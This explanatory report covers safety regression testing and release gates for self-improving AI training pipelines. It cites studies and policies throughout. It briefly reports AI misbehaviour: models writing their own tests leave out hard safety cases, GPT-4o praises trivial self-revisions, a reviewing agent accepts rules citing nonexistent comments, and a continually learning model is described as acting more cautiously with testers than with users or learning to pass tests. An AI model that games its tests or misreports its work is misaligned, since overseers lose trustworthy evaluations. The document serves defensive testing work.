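OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example of a change that was intended for one optional feature but affected the rest of the product. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward favoured answers containing those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the words became more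 common by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

A team can often run only the tests for the affected parts after a small code change, but it needs to run the whole safety suite after a weight update, even if the model trained only on mathematics. Gong and colleagues warn that individually safe updates may be unsafe in combination, as seems to have happened with the withdrawn GPT-4o update. Harness changes fall between code changes and weight updates, because a person can read a new line in a prompt but can't be sure how the model will respond to it.

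### Pass, fail and flaky tests

Google engineers Ziftci and Cavalcanti write that regression testing relies on a key assumption that the same code under the same settings always passes a test or always fails it. Programmers call a test that breaks this rule flaky. According to the Google Testing Blog, almost 16% of Google's tests were flaky to some degree, and about 84% of the switches from pass to fail involved a flaky test. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) describes how developers then stop trusting the tests, ignore failures and merge code with real faults.

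Most safety tests of language models are flaky in this sense, because models usually generate text partly at random. In ordinary software, an engineer can look for the cause of the variation and remove it, but a model's variation is part of the behaviour under test, since a model that refuses a request 95% of the time still helps one in 20 people who ask.

A gate can still return pass or fail, but the result has to depend on a rate and a margin. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists choosing reliable thresholds for such systems as an open problem. Its exploratory tests showed losses in specific risk areas that did not show up in the overall scores.

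Software teams often respond to a flaky test by rerunning it until it passes, but this is dangerous in safety testing. If a bad candidate model has a 20% chance of passing, three attempts raise that chance to 49%. Testers need to fix the number of runs in advance or use a method that remains valid when results are checked repeatedly, such as an e-process.

Many software tests compare a program's output with a stored correct answer. That rarely works for a model, which can word a refusal of the same request in many ways. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) instead proposes checking for broken constraints, such as a weaker refusal or a leak of private data.

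### A test for every past failure

When programmers find a bug, they often write a test that exposes it before they fix it. As *Self Testing Code* explains, the test then stays in the suite so that the bug can't return unnoticed, and the team looks for similar tests it was missing.

Rerunning the same tests after each change carries over well. The framework for regulated software includes a frozen set of tests, drawn from past failures and important tasks, that runs whenever the model, the prompts or the document retrieval system changes. Gong and colleagues add that testers should try to reproduce a new failure on saved earlier versions before blaming the latest update, because the failure may have been there all along.

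One test case usually gives less protection for a model than for code. A code fix can remove the cause of a bug for every input, but a model can learn to refuse one exact prompt and still answer a paraphrase. Testers therefore need to turn each failure into a group of varied prompts and keep some of them out of the training data.

### Finding the faulty change

If a fault appeared somewhere in the last 64 code changes, programmers can find it in six tests by bisection. They test the version in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. The same search works on saved versions of a model, but the tests are noisy. If each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, the search has a 26% chance of ending at the wrong version. Bisection also assumes that every version before some point is good and every later one is bad, which doesn't fit a slow drift.

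When developers trace a regression in code to the change that caused it, they usually end up with a few lines that someone can read. In a self-improvement pipeline, even a correct trace leads only to a round of training, which may have used thousands of examples. To find out which examples mattered, developers may have to retrain the model without some of the data.

OpenAI used a different method to trace the source of ChatGPT's goblin mentions. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins, which suggested that the personality's training was the cause. OpenAI then compared training outputs from the same tasks with and without the words in question, and found the reward that favoured them. This worked because the fault could be found by searching for keywords, which a slight weakening of refusals doesn't have.

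### Releasing to a few users first

Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users and extend the release only if nothing goes wrong. This helps with common faults but not with rare, severe ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one. The person who receives that answer may not report it, because they may have wanted it. Users can also like a fault, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery.

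A small trial can do lasting harm if the model controls tools. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that a successful attack on an agent can expose private data or cause irreversible actions.

A self-improvement pipeline may have no users between rounds to receive a staged release. The closest equivalent would be to let a newly accepted version write only a small part of the next round's data while an older version writes the rest. This would limit the effect of a bad version but wouldn't remove it.

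### Rolling back weights and data

Restoring old weights is easy if the team has kept a copy, and the restored model is identical to the old one. Wu and colleagues note that this doesn't recover the computing time already spent or the improvements the pipeline might have produced on another path. Restoring the weights also doesn't remove the outputs the bad version generated.

OpenAI's training rewarded answers that contained creature words such as "goblin" and "gremlin", and OpenAI used some model-generated answers as examples for further training, which made the words more common still. OpenAI retired its Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its data contained many examples with these words. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

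Suppose a pipeline accepts a faulty version 6 of a model, and testers notice the fault only in version 9. Restoring version 5 removes the fault from the weights, but the next training run can reintroduce it if the training data still include outputs from versions 6 to 9.

A filter works for a word such as "goblin", although OpenAI still had to separate mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate, from mentions of the other creatures. It may miss the hidden traits that subliminal learning can transmit. Deleting everything the suspect versions wrote, whatever it contains, is safer, but the pipeline can do this only if it records which version wrote each example.

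Gong and colleagues recommend tracing other products of the bad version, including saved skills and models trained on its outputs. Testers should record which of these they have tested and found unaffected, and which they haven't tested. After the repair, they should let training continue for a while and test again, because the fault may come back.

### How ease.ml/ci measures test-set wear

In ordinary continuous integration, a test stays equally useful however many times it is run. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) showed in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* why a statistical test set becomes less useful with repeated use. They also built what they believed was the first continuous integration system for machine learning.

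Testers write a condition based on the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy, and the share of predictions on which the two differ. They might require the new model to be at least two points more accurate. They also choose an error tolerance ε and a reliability 1 − δ, which is the probability that the test's conclusions are valid. The system then calculates how many labelled examples they must supply.

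Some results are too close to the limit to show clearly whether the condition is true. Testers decide in advance whether such a result counts as a pass or a fail. For a safety gate it should count as a fail, as in the non-inferiority test.

To measure one model's accuracy, the basic formula is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For a tolerance of one percentage point and a reliability of 0.9999, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.0001, which gives about 46,000 labels. Reusing the test set requires more:

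| Use of the test set | Risk of error allowed in each case | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | δ | about 46,000 |
| 32 models, results hidden from developers | δ/32 | about 63,000 |
| 32 models, each result released | δ/2³² | about 157,000 |

When developers can't see the results, the results can't influence the next model, so the system only has to divide the permitted risk among 32 tests. When developers see each result, they can submit one model after a pass and a different one after a failure. Two results have four possible histories, and *H* results have 2^*H*. The guarantee has to cover all of these histories, because any of them could lead to a model that happens to suit this particular test set.

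The factor 2^*H* adds fewer labels than its size suggests because it appears inside a logarithm. Each released answer adds ln 2/(2ε²), or about 3,500 labels. A new test set for every model would take about two million labels in total. The 3,500 figure assumes that developers learn only whether a model passed or failed. If they saw a score in whole percentage points, there would be 101 possible answers each time, and by the same argument each released answer would add about 23,000 labels.

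The system counts each use of the test set and raises an alarm when the count reaches the planned limit, such as 32. Testers then supply a new set, and developers may use the old one to build better models.

#### Making the labels affordable

Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 tests practical, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Comparing two models requires many more labels. The basic method measures each model's accuracy separately to within half a percentage point, which takes about 267,000 labels if the test results are hidden and 642,000 if they are released.

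The test can need far fewer labels when the two models rarely disagree. If they differ on at most 10% of examples, the requirement falls to about 29,000 labels when results are hidden and 67,000 when they are released. People also need to label only the examples on which the models differ, which takes 2,188 labels for each new model, or about three hours at five seconds per label.

In a test on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text, the basic method would have needed 44,268 labels for a two-point tolerance, while the improved method worked with the 5,509 available. It selected the seventh model instead of the eighth, which was consistent with the models' test accuracy.

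#### Use in a self-training loop

A self-improvement pipeline can't use the smaller test sets that ease.ml/ci allows when results are hidden from developers. In that mode, ease.ml/ci accepts every new model and emails the results to someone outside the development team. A safety gate has to accept or reject each model, and that decision determines which model generates the next training data, so the test result influences the next candidate even if no person sees it.

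Renggli and colleagues offer a compromise that suits a gate. The team keeps a test set while every candidate fails and replaces it after the first pass. Until then, the only possible history is a run of failures, so the test set needs the same number of examples as it would if the results were hidden. By the same reasoning, if nearly every candidate passes the gate, the team can instead replace the set after the first failure.

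Safety suites are far smaller than any of these test sets. With 400 prompts and 32 released answers, the basic method can guarantee a score only to within about 20 points. This bound assumes the worst case, in which developers exploit every answer. The reuse bias that Hamm and Zhang measured was much smaller, so the formula is a poor predictor of how quickly a test becomes unreliable with reuse. It does show how weak the guarantee is for a small, heavily reused suite.

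### Who controls the gate

Renggli and colleagues distinguish the team that supplies the test set and sets the requirements from the team that submits models. The same people may do both jobs, but then only self-discipline keeps the test data out of development. In an automated loop, a program with access to the test files may submit the models.

Wu and colleagues protect the evaluator and restrict access to the test data. The pipeline must also freeze the candidate and set aside part of the error budget before it receives any test results. Interrupted tests still count, and restarting the program must not reset the count. Otherwise, a loop could repeat a test until the candidate passed by chance.

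A protected gate can still be faulty. Zhang (2026), in *From Software Factory to Solution Factory*, studied a pipeline in which AI agents wrote software and proposed changes to the pipeline itself. Over 20 days, ten defects were found in its gates, the scripts and prompts that decided whether work had passed. The pipeline's own tests of the gates caught none of them. A second agent, assigned to independent testing, found eight, all in versions that had passed those tests. Acceptance testing and ordinary use revealed one each.

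Some of the gate defects blocked good work, but others hid problems. One gate mishandled spaces in a report, so a "pass" could conceal open defects. Another counted a required test as present because its name appeared in a comment. The fix for one defect introduced another. The study covers a single operator's related projects, and the paper was written by the pipeline it describes, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. It does show that a broken gate can pass all its own tests.

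#### Testing the gate with known failures

A direct way to check a gate is to give it something it should reject. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with software for handling support tickets. When the testers removed important safety constraints from the instructions, the share of cases that met the policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points on two datasets, and the gate rejected both versions. It also rejected a subtler change that lowered that share by 8 and 2 points.

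In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) pairs each formal safety rule with deliberately broken models of the system, and the checker must catch every one. Developers write the tests for a new feature before they write the feature, so they can't fit the tests to the result. All the results come from Soni's own test suite, and the formal checks cover simplified models with at most 291 states, not the behaviour of a neural network. The idea still transfers easily. A safety gate should reject a copy of the current model that testers have altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and copies with slightly weakened refusals would show how small a loss the gate can detect.

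#### Models that write their own tests

A model that writes the tests for its own successor may leave out the difficult ones. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their answers. In one set of runs, each model had to create a "better" version of itself and chose its own questions for testing the drafts. The table shows what the models asked.

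| Model | Test conversations | Requests with a possible harmful use | Longer conversations that challenged an answer | Questions reused to check earlier gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 122 | 8% | 7 of 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 129 | 0% | 0 of 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 237 | 3% | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 436 | 3% | 8 of 34 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 531 | 0% | 0 of 162 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 309 | 6% | 2 of 25 | 3 |

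Most of the questions were routine requests for help, and none of the models produced anything like a safety suite when left to choose. Only Grok-4 often repeated a question in a later round, which is the basic step in regression testing. The instructions didn't ask for safety tests, so the models might have done better with a clearer task, and newer models might also do better.

The models also differed in how strictly they judged their own work. Across all of Stroganov's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 71.6% of its drafts and GPT-4o discarded 3.6%. In one run, GPT-4o made 101 successive revisions and called a new version a "remarkable evolution", though it had mostly replaced adjectives and section titles.

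Using a different model as the judge would help, but it may miss the same failures as the proposer. People should write, or at least select, the core tests in the suite, and models can then add more attacks.

### Automated approval and human sign-off

Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026), in *Admitted Is Not Effective*, tested automated approval in a pipeline that wrote code for 880 tasks. After every ten training tasks, one agent proposed new working rules based on reviewers' comments, and a second agent running on the same model accepted or rejected them. It accepted 55 of 89 proposals. Most of the 34 rejected proposals lacked enough evidence, and eight cited comments that didn't exist.

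The gate filtered out unsupported claims, but the accepted rules did not measurably improve the work. On separate test tasks, the pipeline solved 62 of 240 problems with the original rules and 56 with the new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gate had checked the reasons for each rule but not its effects. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues propose rerunning tasks with and without each change. They estimate that detecting a moderate effect on the number of review comments would take about 225 paired runs per change, but each batch contained only ten tasks.

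Human approval can create a backlog. In Zhang's pipeline, a person had to approve every change to the scripts. The number of proposals per completed task rose from 0.40 in the first project to 1.50 in the fifth, although the later projects were smaller. Of 88 proposals, the operator applied 36, rejected none and left 52 waiting. The approval step therefore delayed proposals more than it screened them out, although they may all have been good.

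*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found no strong evidence that human review gates work. It adds that a gate can work only if the reviewer's decision controls what runs next. If the pipeline starts training on a candidate's data while the reviewer is still reading, a rejection comes too late to keep that data out of training.

People are still useful for noticing faults that nobody thought to test for. The check that first measured the goblins included those words because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked for them to be added. A reviewer who signs off on test scores adds little without also reading the answers that changed.

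Soni lets the system tighten its own safety rules automatically if the change passes the tests, but requires a person to approve any change that loosens them. A program can tell tightening from loosening because the rules are explicit, such as a threshold or a list of blocked actions. The same approach can't sort candidate models, because a weight update may make a model stricter about weapons and laxer about privacy. It does suit the gate's own settings. A pipeline could reject candidates automatically but require a person's approval to widen a margin, delete a test or replace the judge model.

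## How often to test, and when old results expire

A gate can run before every release, or after every round, a set number of training steps, a set increase in training compute, or a set period of time. Each trigger misses something, so the right choice depends on what the test is meant to catch.

### Possible triggers

Training steps are easy to count, but the amount a model changes in each step varies. Nghiem and colleagues saw a model's activations shift much faster when they trained all the weights than when they trained a small added set. A testing interval that suits one training method can therefore be far too long for another.

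Testing once per round checks each version of the model before it generates training data. But a round can be as short as a single training step. Absolute Zero generates new puzzles for every update, and no team could run a full safety suite that often.

Tests before release protect users, but by then many versions may already have written training data for later ones. Compute thresholds make sense for dangerous-capability evaluations, since much larger training runs can bring new abilities. They are even worse than release dates for scheduling regression tests, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests after very little training. If each round adds 1% of the original model's training compute, a rule that requires a test whenever total compute doubles will not apply until round 100.

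Retesting after a set time catches changes that have nothing to do with training, such as new attacks. But a loop that completes one round a day produces about 90 versions in three months, so a three-month limit alone could leave many of them untested. Tight deadlines also harm tests that need expert work. Anthropic (2026), in its record of changes to its safety policy, describes finishing a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline in 2024. The company thought the extra days had improved the tests and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Those evaluations tried to draw out a model's best performance, which takes skill. A computer can run a list of harmful requests overnight, so the two kinds of test don't need the same interval.

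### Cost and delay

The table below uses the earlier example of a refusal rate that falls steadily from 98% to 78% over 200 steps, close to the steepest early declines that Liu and colleagues measured. Its last column gives the number of prompts each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting the drop over the first interval, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Steps between tests | Loss in the first interval | Prompts per version |
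|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 point | about 3,000 |
| 20 | 2 points | about 900 |
| 50 | 5 points | about 210 |
| 100 | 10 points | about 80 |
| 200 | 20 points | about 30 |

Testing every 10 steps would take at least 60,000 answers over the 200 steps. A single test at the end would take about 30 answers, but by then the model would be answering more than a fifth of harmful requests.

These figures treat every test as a separate comparison with the version one interval earlier. Testers can do much better by keeping a running total of failures, as in a cumulative-sum chart. Suppose they give the model 100 prompts every 10 steps and raise an alarm if the first five tests produce at least 17 failures in total. By step 50, a model that stayed as safe as the original would fail on about 10 of the 500 prompts and would set off the alarm about 3% of the time. The declining model would fail on about 25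 and set it off about 96% of the time. A single test with 1,000 prompts at step 100 would use twice as many prompts and detect the decline 50 steps later.

This calculation requires a good estimate of the original model's failure rate, which takes one large test at the start. It also leaves out the fixed overhead of each test, such as loading the model and the judge.

When safety breaks suddenly, the interval between tests matters more than the number of prompts. A hundred prompts are usually enough to detect a 10-point loss. If the break is equally likely at any step, it goes unnoticed for an average of 5 steps when tests run every 10 steps, and 100 steps when they run every 200.

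Developers can also save more checkpoints than they test. If the test at step 100 fails, they can test the saved copies from steps 10 to 90 to find where the loss began. This saves computing time when nothing goes wrong, but it doesn't help them detect the loss any sooner.

### A schedule in tiers

A tiered schedule runs cheap tests often and expensive tests at the points where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

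| When | What to run | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| At each checkpoint | About 100 prompts, which can come from saturated tests | Run the full suite immediately |
| Before another model trains on the candidate's data | The full suite | Reject the candidate |
| Before release | The full suite in the harness that users will get, and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave | Repair the model or don't release it |

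Suppose the full suite contains ten tests with 2,400 prompts each, roughly the number needed for a 1-point margin. Running it at 20 checkpoints in a round would take 480,000 answers from the candidate. Running the small suite at each checkpoint and the full suite once would take 26,000, about 5% as many.

Some false alarms are acceptable in the small suite, because an alarm only means running the full suite sooner. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of rounds with 20 checks will have at least one. A candidate that passes the small suite should still take every other required test. The full suite also needs separate prompts, because the small suite's are used 20 times per round and quickly become less useful for testing.

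OpenAI already varies its checks by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in research in closed-off computing environments, giving models in internal use alignment tests and close monitoring, and protecting public releases against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

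### Before the next version trains

In a self-training loop, the second tier matters most. Suppose each accepted version writes 10,000 training examples and version 6 is faulty. If the gate catches the fault straight away, the developers lose one training run. If they find it three rounds later, they have 30,000 suspect examples and three successors trained on some of them.

Testing must finish before the next version starts training on the candidate model's data. The candidate can generate data while the tests are still running, as long as the pipeline holds that data back until the candidate passes. If the candidate fails, this wastes computing time but doesn't affect the next version.

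When a model has to act in the world to produce its data, as an agent does when it practises on live websites, holding the data back is not enough. The candidate has to be tested before it produces any data, and in simulation as far as possible. Robots are the clearest case. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that each new version takes robot time and supervision and causes wear, and that restoring old software does not repair a damaged object.

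Absolute Zero has no natural pause between writing data and training on it, so its developers would have to create one. They could stop every 50 steps to run the suite and, if the model fails, restore the last copy that passed. After restoring it, they would also have to delete the puzzles written since that copy was saved, because the model sees some of its earlier puzzles when it writes new ones.

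### What AI companies have committed to

AI companies' published rules mainly cover catastrophic risks, and their deadlines are much longer than a round of self-training. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. The report covers all public models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes work or by automating research. Any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this criterion.

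Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, of the two kinds above, than any model it has analysed in public. The analysis is then due within 30 days.

The first rule depends on capability, so it would not apply to an update that refuses fewer requests but is no more capable than its predecessor. The second could apply to a version that behaves worse, but only if the added risk is significant. Even then, a loop with daily rounds could produce 30 more versions before the analysis is due. These are deadlines for publishing, and Anthropic may well test more often. But they cannot replace a gate, because a series of small safety losses might never meet either condition.

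The policy's plans for models that can automate AI research come closer to what a self-training loop needs. Anthropic intends to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including training data that conflict with the principles it has published for its models. These logs would help developers trace a fault to the version that produced it.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, so the check would take place during training. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration, and it was still writing the framework in September. The proposed trigger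 suits a self-training loop, where a gate also determines whether training continues.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposes principles for US legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. If a model had significantly greater capabilities, no one could use it to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. That period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

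Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Most early objections are that the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the idea but estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

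Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two analyses are not independent, since both use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

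Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case with six more generations of Claude and finds the offer of a 14-day wait for each, 84 days in total, wholly inadequate. Häggström would rather stop development altogether, and Lifland wants to pause AI research while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

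These estimates measure how much later very capable AI would arrive. For safety testing, the wait has to be long enough to find a fault. Two weeks is plenty for an automated suite but short for outside experts. Under Anthropic's own policy, external reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, so a review of that length would outlast a 14-day wait. A wait also ends on a fixed date whether or not the model is safe, so it can allow time for safety tests but can't replace a requirement to pass them. Amodei's other principles would add that requirement, since they include mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a model's release or internal use.

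The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is the harder problem for a self-training loop. If each round improves the model only slightly, every version might fail to qualify, even though the twentieth is far more capable than the first. Lifland's estimates use the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A 60-day wait for every round would limit a pipeline to six rounds a year. A workable rule would compare each version with the last one that completed the wait, for the same reason that a gate needs a fixed reference version to detect drift.

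### When a result stops applying

A safety score describes one set of weights, tested in a particular harness with particular tools and requests. When any of these changes, the score expires in the sense that it may no longer describe the system in use, though it is still a true record of the earlier test.

| What changed | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A round of training, even on mathematics alone | Everything |
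| Harness | A new standing instruction or a set of saved notes | Everything that runs in that harness |
| Tools and permissions | An agent can now send email or make payments | Tasks in which the agent could do damage |
| Use | A coding model now answers patients' questions | Harmful and harmless requests typical of the new users |
| Known attacks | Someone finds a new way around refusals | The incumbent as well as the candidate |

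A new judge model only requires testers to rescore the stored answers.

The harness row is strict because saved notes alone almost halved the rate at which the Qwen3-Coder agent refused malicious-code requests. A robot's test results can also expire when its hardware changes, even if nobody changes the software. Luo and colleagues note that grippers wear and calibration drifts with practice.

Expired results can become valid again. If developers restore version 5 after a fault in version 6, the old results for version 5 apply again, as long as the harness, tools and use are the same as before. The results would not cover an attack discovered after those tests.

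Rerunning the whole suite after every edited line in a prompt would be too expensive for most teams. They can run the small suite after each minor edit and the full suite after a set number of edits since the last full test. If a team will accept a 1-point drop in its safety score between full tests and believes that each edit lowers the score by at most 0.2 points, it can allow five edits. That belief is the weak part of the calculation. Safety can fail suddenly after a run of harmless changes, so five good results on the small suite do not guarantee that the sixth edit is safe.

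### Models that keep learning after release

This definition is hard to apply when a model's weights keep changing while people use it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence as training, freezing, evaluating and deploying a model. People then use the same frozen copy that passed the tests. In continual learning there is no frozen copy, because the model keeps updating in response to its users. Strictly speaking, a test result then expires with the first update, so when a government institute publishes a report on a model it has tested, users may already be talking to a slightly different one.

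The essay's main example is a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. It could become less safe in three ways without anyone attacking it:

- Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
- Users object to refusals, usually with good reason, and it learns to give in. If 95 of every 100 people who object are honest, the other five will get help as well.
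- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and becomes more cautious with them than with ordinary users.

In January 2026, the essay described continual learning at scale as still some way off for frontier models, and distinguished it from a chatbot's memory, which is easier to repair. That difference matters less for deciding when test results expire. Saved notes can change behaviour too, so an agent that keeps notes on its work after release already has no fixed version to test.

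One solution is for the company to serve a frozen copy that has passed the tests while a second copy learns from the conversations. Once a week, say, the company tests the second copy, which replaces the first if it passes. This turns continual learning into an ordinary pipeline with weekly rounds. Users get improvements up to a week late, or later if the candidate fails, but that seems a small drawback for a test result that applies to the model they are using.

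If a company insists on live updates, it needs a limit on how far the model may move from the last tested version. The essay proposes such limits, with automatic re-evaluation when the model exceeds them. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned and using separate components for safety behaviour and for learning. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. A limit on the share of test prompts that the current and last tested versions handle differently would be easier to interpret than a limit on the distance between their weights.

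If a model learns from every conversation, continuous testing also trains it, and it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy of the current model with learning switched off, then deleting the copy. The live model keeps learning in the meantime, so the tests have to be quick compared with how fast it changes.

If a million users each have a personalised model with its own weights, testers can examine only a sample. If 300 randomly chosen models all pass, testers can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the million, or 10,000 models, would fail. Giving each of the 300 the small suite of 100 prompts would require 30,000 answers.

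The essay's more ambitious idea is to check the model's internal refusal mechanisms after every batch of updates. This might be faster than testing behaviour and might reveal damage before users see it, but current methods for finding those mechanisms assume that the model isn't changing. Nghiem and colleagues built an early version of the idea, a monitor for models in training, but it rarely gave advance warning.
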